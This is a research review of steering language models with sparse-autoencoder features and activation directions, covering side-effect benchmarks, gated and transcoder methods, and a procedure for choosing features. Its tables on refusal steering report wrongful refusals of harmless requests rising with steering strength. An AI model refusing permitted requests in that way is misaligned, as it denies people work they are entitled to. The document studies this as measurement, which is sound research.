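Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool, Auto Steer, that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. It writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises the activation values. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each response showed the requested behaviour, and rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

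| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

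The paper's abstract reports accuracy drops from 66 to 46 per cent and from 87 to 73 per cent, but these are differences between prompting and Auto Steer. Compared with the unsteered model, Auto Steer lowers accuracy by 17.8 and 12.1 percentage points, which is still a lot for a change of about half a point in the behaviour score.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. On the larger model, however, prompting preserved accuracy while barely changing behaviour, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02. Some requests also left little room for change, since answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for being professional. The trade-off is clearer for requests that the unsteered answers didn't satisfy. Steering the 8B model to be humorous damaged both task performance and the text, leaving accuracy at 32.2 per cent and coherence at 1.4.

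Across all responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3. Coherence therefore explains roughly a tenth of the variation in whether an answer was right, so it can't replace an accuracy test. Accuracy reflects formatting as well as knowledge, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The researchers call the trade-off "fundamental", but their evidence is too limited to support that, since they studied one tool and didn't test its edits at several strengths.

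### Eight evaluators and eleven metrics

The broadest test so far dates from October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, mostly with the concepts from *AxBench*. They measured side effects with eight evaluators, three of which supply two metrics each:

| Evaluator | Metrics | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
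| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Instruction relevance, fluency | The answer to the present instruction |
| IFEval | Accuracy | Instructions that a program can check |
| MMLU | Accuracy | Knowledge |
| SuperGLUE | Average task score | Language understanding |
| MATH | Accuracy | Mathematics, easiest level only |
| TruthfulQA | Accuracy | Resistance to common misconceptions |
| BBQ | Bias with ambiguous context, bias with clear context | Social stereotypes |
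| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused | Safety behaviour |

For each metric, they subtract the steered score from the unsteered one and divide by the metric's range, so that a positive number means damage. For metrics where lower is better, they reverse the subtraction. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven results:

$$\text{Side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

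Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ and $s_j$ is that metric's range, which is 2 for each of the judge's two ratings and 1 for every other metric.

No activation steering method beat prompting on both concept strength and composite side effect. The best of them, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies the steering strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

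Yang and colleagues also recalculated the composite with a million random weightings of the metrics. On the larger model, no other method beat prompting on both concept strength and damage at once in 99.9 per cent of the weightings, and this fell to 92 per cent when they concentrated the weight on a few metrics. A-PSR can still produce a stronger concept for someone willing to accept the damage.

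SAE features did badly. The next table shows results on the larger model for 50 text concepts with English prompts, with each method at the strength that worked best overall. Scores are on the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
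| SAE, feature with highest AUROC | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both SAE methods lowered relevance scores more than they raised concept scores. Choosing the feature by AUROC again made no real difference to the target effect, though it was associated with somewhat less damage on this model. On the smaller model, the AUROC choice was worse on all three measures. The random direction is only a loose control because its length isn't matched to that of the SAE directions. The labelled feature also reduced relevance more on non-English prompts than on English ones, with an average loss of 0.44 across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

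The composite is a poor substitute for the eleven separate numbers. If MMLU accuracy fell as far as it did in Phi-3 Mini, from 68.8 to 36.0 per cent, and nothing else changed, the composite would be just 0.03. Improvements on some metrics also cancel losses on others, and some of those improvements may not be real. A model that writes gibberish neither answers harmful requests nor refuses harmless ones, so it could look safer on both JailbreakBench metrics. A model that guesses at random on BBQ would tend to show little bias. The behaviour scores can therefore be interpreted only alongside the fluency and ability scores. Methods also rank differently on different metrics. On the larger model, the ranking by wrongful refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

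### Varying the strength with the input

None of these losses proves that the features themselves are at fault, since a better way of applying a direction might avoid part of the damage. The conditional clamp on Phi-3 Mini points that way, but it makes one decision for a whole prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, decide separately for each token. They first released the method in December 2025. When the intervention adds a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$, it becomes

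$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha\, d$$

The gate $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained a small classifier in each layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences and used its estimated probability of toxicity as the gate. With $\alpha = 8$, a token with a gate value of 0.05 is pushed by 0.4, and one with a value of 0.9 is pushed by 7.2.

They tested the gate on existing steering methods, including CAA, which adds a difference in means, and LinEAS, which learns an adjustment for each layer. For each method, they picked the least toxic setting that lost at most 3 per cent on MMLU and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5 per cent.

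| Toxicity of the output, per cent | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gain appears as lower toxicity because the limits keep the damage roughly constant.

Gating avoids damaging text that doesn't need steering, but the text it does steer can still come out incoherent. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. With CAA alone, a story about an old man and his sons turned into a remark about programming, while the gated version continued the story. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, however, gated CAA produced incoherent text about the monkey living in a text file. Gating is also better suited to removing unwanted content than to adding a concept,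 because someone who wants the Eiffel Tower in every answer, for example, has no inputs on which to switch the steering off.

### Replacing the layer that receives the push

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, released in September 2026, change the model instead of the strength. They replace one MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's state separately, with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a large dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP computes from its input instead of rebuilding that input. During training, a temporary steering vector pushes on the transcoder's features, and the training objective has three parts:

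- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its responses to a set of harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
- With steering off, its predictions should match the original model's, including on general text.

The researchers then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit an ordinary steering method to the new model.

The steering target was corrigibility, here a preference for answers that accept correction or modification. Steering towards it can make a model comply with more harmful requests, so compliance was measured on 1,073 requests from three datasets kept out of training. With a steering vector trained only on the target, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 42.5 to 14.4 per cent on Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0 to 12.9 per cent on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the target score rose from 74.1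 to 84.7 per cent and harmful compliance also fell.

These gains are large, but they concern one behaviour that the training was designed to protect. The training objective includes general text only with steering off, so it does not directly protect arithmetic while steering is on. Yu and colleagues also need examples of the target behaviour to train the replacement, and a very different target might require another replacement. Because the transcoder's output replaces the MLP's without an error term, the side effects of steering should be measured against the model with the transcoder in place and steering off.

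No published work tests the token-level gate or the trained replacement with single SAE features. For single features, the best evidence that the steering method matters is the conditional clamp on Phi-3 Mini, which recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and kept about three quarters of the gain in refusals. The choice of feature also mattered in that experiment, since GSM8K accuracy under the same permanent clamp was 35.6 per cent with one refusal feature and 76.9 per cent with the other.

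## Choosing a steering feature from several measurements

O'Brien and colleagues learned how much their two refusal features differed only after running the benchmarks with each one. Running them for every feature in a dictionary isn't feasible, so researchers need a way to narrow down the candidates first. Some have tried to predict side effects from an SAE's weights and activations. Others rank features by how closely their activations track success on a task. Both approaches can shorten the list, but researchers still have to test the remaining features by steering with them.

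### Predicting side effects from feature statistics

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with strength 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded the change in the scores (logits) of all possible next tokens. Two outcomes were of interest:

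- **Stability** is how consistently the push changes the next-token scores. Duan compares the change on each passage with the average change, using cosine similarity. An average of 1 means that the push has the same kind of effect on every passage.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

The predictors came from the SAE and from unsteered passages. They included how often a feature fires, which features fire with it, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, and how strongly its direction promotes particular tokens. Another was crowding, or how closely the nearest decoder directions resemble the feature's own. A regression fitted to four fifths of the features predicted the outcomes for the rest. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured outcomes.

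| Model | Stability, all statistics | Stability, firing frequency only | Collateral spread, all statistics | Collateral spread, firing frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

"All statistics" leaves out activation strength, which Duan treated as a rival explanation. The correlations are respectable for measurements that take so little compute, but the best single predictor changed from model to model. Crowding was the best predictor of collateral spread in GPT-2-small (0.47), while the direct effect on tokens was the best in Pythia and Llama (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between encoder length and stability (0.35). Someone with a new model therefore has to steer with a few hundred of its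 features and fit the regression to the results before predicting anything about the others.

Duan also used the predictions to choose features. Duan ranked held-out features with the regression, then compared 25 to 32 features from the top of each ranking with the same number from the bottom, using new passages. Here, collateral spread is the count divided by the size of the change in the logits.

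| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2-small improved significantly in both spread and stability, and its improvement in spread was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Pythia's features improved only in stability, and Llama's only in spread. On Gemma, the predicted-clean features had almost the same spread as randomly chosen ones (0.433 and 0.434), so the ranking helped at most to avoid the worst features. Switching Llama to a dictionary four times as large preserved most of the predictive power, but the improvement was then in stability instead of spread.

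None of this involved generated text, and a strength of 1 is small. Louapre needed a strength of 8.5 to get a closely related Llama model to mention the Eiffel Tower in its answers. In GPT-2-small, the advantage in spread was no longer significant at a strength of 2. Stability also doesn't indicate whether the effect is wanted.

### Crowded features need weaker pushes

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how strongly one has to steer. They studied only refusal, in four chat models. For 75 to 300 candidate features per model and layer, they looked for the lowest strength on a fixed grid that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's crowding, measured here as its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions. Crowding depends only on the SAE's weights, so one can calculate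 it without running the model.

A negative correlation in the table means that more crowded features needed less strength.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the target | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
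| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | about 0 | +0.28 |

The last column is more relevant to choosing a feature than the middle one, which Khan and colleagues emphasise, because nobody knows in advance which features will reach the target. The two columns differ greatly at layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model. On Qwen, the relationship disappeared among the features that worked, and over all features it had the opposite sign. The researchers attribute this partly to how the Qwen SAE was trained. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama SAE was the same type and gave negative correlations.

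Even where the correlation is strong, crowding only helps to rank features. A regression on crowding and two related statistics explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in required strength, so it can't reliably predict the strength a feature needs.

The proposed mechanism is that steering one feature also pushes along the directions of its neighbours, and these effects add up when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. For example, if two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features in the larger Gemma model were about three times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal candidates.

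A push that spreads to neighbouring features may also cause more side effects. In Duan's GPT-2-small data, crowded features disturbed more features in the later layer. The features that need the weakest push could therefore cause the most side effects, although the weaker push might make up for this. No one has yet measured both the push needed and the side effects on the same features.

Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, and their refusal rates do not account for text degeneration. They removed degenerate outputs, about 24 per cent of the total at layer 20, before calculating those rates. A feature could therefore reach the target refusal rate at a low strength while making many outputs degenerate.

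### Correlation with success

One can also check which features are active when the model does what one wants, instead of looking at the weights. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) records SAE activations on the tokens a model generates while answering a set of questions, and calculates how each feature's activation correlates with answering correctly. It then uses the feature's average activation on correct answers as the steering strength.

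They tried three ways of using the correlations. The first steers with the most correlated feature in the whole model, and the second with the most correlated feature in each layer. The third starts from the per-layer set, tests the features by steering, and keeps those that improve on the unsteered model's validation score. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. BBQ is the social bias test mentioned earlier.

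| Percentage | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | One per layer, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Harmful requests refused | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Pruning reduced the drop on GSM8K from 14 points to about one. It didn't help in every case, and the refusal result is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points across five runs. The number of features that survived pruning is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 survived for refusals but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each of the 31 had the highest correlation in its layer, but steering with most of them didn't improve the MMLU-Pro score.

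Cho and colleagues also report a "side effect ratio", the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, it was 0.21 with one feature per layer, compared with 0.41 after fine-tuning. The ratio covers only the task that the features were chosen for, so it doesn't measure damage to other abilities. Their control with random features is also weak. With those features, the model scored 6.3 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, so they must have stopped it from giving valid answers.

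Several methods score every feature by how differently it behaves on good and bad outputs, then steer with the top 100 or more together. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested this ranking by keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 attempts, some of these sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original top 100. This is only suggestive, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one by luck. Success rates also levelled off or fell as they added more features, which is better evidence that a high-scoring feature doesn't necessarily improve steering.

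Their explanation is that SAEs often split one concept among several similar features, only some of which score highly. They therefore add the nearest neighbours of the highest-ranked features, giving less weight to less similar ones. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, this raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons of model, task and scoring method. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and 17 of the gains were significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. The tables also give inconsistent baselines for Gemma-2-2B on one task, 73.8 and 68.6 per cent.

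Neighbouring features in the dictionary don't always share a meaning, so a rule that adds neighbours automatically will sometimes add unrelated ones. For a task about reducing toxic language, one high-ranked feature had the label "medical test results and their implications", and its closest neighbour was a feature for punctuation marks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues show that activation scores rank features in the wrong order, while Cho and colleagues start from such scores and then discard the features that fail a steering test. Activation statistics are good enough for a shortlist, but the final choice should depend on how steering with each feature changes the output.

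### A selection procedure

The evidence so far supports the following procedure for a single feature:

1. Decide what the feature is for, how much damage is acceptable and which strengths to test.
2. Measure activations on texts with the concept, hard negatives and neutral texts, and shortlist the 10 or 20 features with the highest AUROC.
3. Steer briefly with each one, or calculate its attribution for the concept, and drop those with no noticeable effect.
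4. Steer with the remaining features at several strengths on a set of development prompts. Score target effect, preservation and degeneration at each strength, with unsteered answers and matched random directions for comparison.
5. Discard every combination of feature and strength that exceeds the degeneration limit or falls below the preservation floor.
6. Choose the combination with the largest remaining target effect.
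7. Test that combination once on fresh prompts, including tasks unrelated to the concept.

The shortlist should include features whose AUROC is slightly below the best, because small differences in AUROC are a poor guide to how well features steer, as the real estate features in SAEScientist-Bench showed. A quick output test should also be lenient, since the output score undervalues features that slightly promote many words.

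Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give another reason to accept slightly lower selectivity. When they trained linear probes using only the directions that most affect a model's output, detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but the steering score rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. They tested probes and differences in means, so the result may not fully apply to SAE features.

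Their method of choosing a strength should carry over more easily. They had the model continue 16 neutral openings at each of 14 strengths between 0.4 and 100. In five-fold cross-validation, one divides the openings into five groups, picks the strength that scores best on four groups and records that strength's score on the fifth. One repeats this with each group held out in turn, so no opening helps determine the strength at which it is scored. If the strengths chosen in the five rounds differ widely, the choice depends too much on particular prompts and needs more data.

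Cross-validating the strength doesn't correct for choosing the best of many features on the same prompts. Estimating how well the whole procedure performs would also require choosing the feature again within each round. It is simpler to make all the choices on the development prompts, then test the chosen feature once on fresh ones. Its score will probably drop a little, because some of the luck that got it chosen won't be repeated.

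The prompts should also resemble the ones the feature will be used on. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that best promotes a concept in one context and then tried it in another. Its alignment there was less than a tenth of that of the new context's own best direction in early layers, and at most four tenths in later layers. So a feature that works on story openings could easily fail on technical questions.

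### Hard limits and combined scores

The alternative to steps 5 and 6 is to combine all the measurements into one score and choose the highest. Data from Cho and colleagues show how much this decision can matter. They used several multiples of their default strength to steer Gemma-2-2B towards refusing harmful requests. The project page for *CorrSteer* (2025) also gives results for a quarter of the default strength.

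| Multiple of default strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.4% | 5.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the default strength because it is "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on another. The three weaker settings, including no steering, are also Pareto-optimal. Cho and colleagues also describe wrongful refusals as low, although the default strength makes them nine times as common.

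The best steering strength is half the default if wrongful refusals are limited to 10 per cent, and the default if they are limited to 25 per cent. A combined score, the correct refusal rate minus the wrongful refusal rate, is highest at a quarter of the default. The default would score highest only if a percentage point of correct refusals counted more than 2.2 times as much as a percentage point of wrongful ones. Every combined score sets a relative weight like this, often as an unintended result of its formula.

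The bottom row shows why degeneration needs its own limit. Cho and colleagues report that the model collapses at double strength, but its wrongful refusals look acceptable and its MMLU score has dropped by only about two points. This setting could pass both a floor on MMLU accuracy and a limit on wrongful refusals.

Hard limits also have a drawback, because they can separate features that no realistic test can tell apart. With a limit of 5 per cent, a feature at 4.9 per cent passes and one at 5.1 per cent fails. A combined score changes gradually and still ranks the features when none meets the limits, so it is useful for comparing methods or breaking ties. But it always ranks some feature first, even when none is good enough for someone who has to use the output.

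### An example with three features

Suppose a researcher wants a model to bring sailing into everyday answers. The shortlist and the output test leave three features, A, B and C, with AUROCs of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.93. The researcher has decided to accept at most 5 per cent degenerate answers and an average preservation rating of at least 3 out of 4. Without steering, none of the answers to the 80 development prompts is degenerate and preservation averages 3.7. The invented results, with target effect on a scale from 0 to 1, look like this:

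| Feature and strength | Target effect | Preservation | Degenerate answers | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.15 | 3.5 | 1 of 80 | Yes |
| A, medium | 0.60 | 2.4 | 14 of 80 | No |
| A, high | 0.85 | 1.1 | 41 of 80 | No |
| B, low | 0.20 | 3.6 | 0 of 80 | Yes |
| B, medium | 0.45 | 3.3 | 1 of 80 | Yes |
| B, high | 0.70 | 2.6 | 6 of 80 | No |
| C, low | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0 of 80 | Yes |
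| C, medium | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 of 80 | Yes |
| C, high | 0.40 | 3.2 | 2 of 80 | Yes |

Feature B at medium strength is the best choice because it has the largest target effect within the limits. Feature C at high strength comes close, so it is a sensible backup. Feature A has the highest AUROC and the largest target effect overall, but at the only strength where the answers are usable, they hardly mention sailing.

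The researcher would have chosen a different setting by using a combined score. The harmonic mean of target effect, preservation divided by 4 and the share of answers that aren't degenerate is 0.67 for B at medium strength and 0.74 at high strength. High strength scores higher because the increase in target effect outweighs the losses on the other two measures, even though it breaks both limits.

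The researcher then tests B at medium strength on 200 new prompts. The target effect is 0.41, preservation averages 3.2, and three answers are degenerate. B is within the limits again, but whether that is good enough depends on how well this sample estimates the true rate of degenerate answers.

### How many clean outputs are enough

The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed count. If $x$ of $n$ answers are degenerate and $\hat p = x/n$, the upper end of the interval is

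$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If no answer is degenerate, this simplifies to

$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

For 20 clean answers, the bound is 3.84 divided by 23.84, or 16 per cent, so a feature that ruins one answer in seven could pass a test with 20 prompts.

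| Degenerate answers | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 43% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 16% |
| 0 of 73 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 of 110 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 of 80 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The upper bound falls to 5 per cent after 73 answers if none are degenerate, or after 110 if one is. The top row corresponds to the five calibration prompts in SAEScientist-Bench. In the sailing example, 80 answers with one degenerate were too few to show that feature B meets the 5 per cent limit, but 200 answers with three degenerate were enough. A fourth degenerate answer would have pushed the bound just above 5 per cent.

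The upper bound would be too strict for the sweep, because with 80 prompts only a setting with no degenerate answers would pass. It makes more sense to use the observed rate in the sweep and the upper bound in the final test. Some bad settings will then pass the sweep, which is another reason to run the final test. For example, a setting with a true degeneration rate of 10 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of producing four or fewer degenerate answers in 80.

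The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Judging the same answer twice doesn't double the sample, and several answers to one prompt usually provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. For the two real estate features in SAEScientist-Bench, GPT-4o flagged degraded text in 13 of 40 judgements for one and 21 of 40 for the other. The Wilson intervals are 20 to 48 per cent and 37 to 67 per cent, but the real uncertainty is greater because each set of 40 judgements covers only 20 answers. The data therefore don't establish which feature degrades text more often, but both rates are far above any limit a user is likely to accept.

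Average ratings have a margin of error too. If preservation ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.4 points with 20 prompts and 0.2 with 80. So a preservation average of 3.1 on 20 prompts doesn't show that a feature meets a minimum of 3.

### Detection, suppression and amplification

Someone who only wants to detect a concept doesn't need the decoder direction and can skip the steering tests. AUROC matters more here, but it isn't enough when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and a feature flags 9 of those along with 1 per cent of the others. Its AUROC could be 0.99, yet only 9 of its roughly 109 flags would be correct. The test should include the concept at a realistic frequency and count false alarms at the threshold the detector will use.

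For suppression, the feature must be active wherever the concept appears, because ablating it changes nothing where it is inactive. Coverage therefore matters as much as a low rate of false alarms. If the SAE has split the concept among several features, the others may still represent it after one is ablated. Selectivity keeps ablation from altering unrelated text, whereas subtracting a fixed vector changes every token it is applied to, even where the concept is absent. Cho and colleagues subtracted the directions of features associated with wrong answers, one per layer. This evidently didn't remove the cause of the wrong answers, since accuracy fell from 14.0 to 0.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 75.4 to 12.2 per cent on BBQ questions with a clear answer.

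Amplifying a concept depends most on the feature's decoder direction, and it is the use in which degeneration is hardest to avoid. The feature can occasionally activate when the concept is absent, provided the steered text is about the right concept. The choice of test prompts matters more, because the context limits how far steering can promote a concept. When Shafran and Geva steered at strengths that kept the average fluency rating at or above 80 per cent of the maximum, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5 per cent. It is therefore likely to be much easier to bring sailing into holiday advice than into a tax calculation, and a test should include both if users will ask for both.
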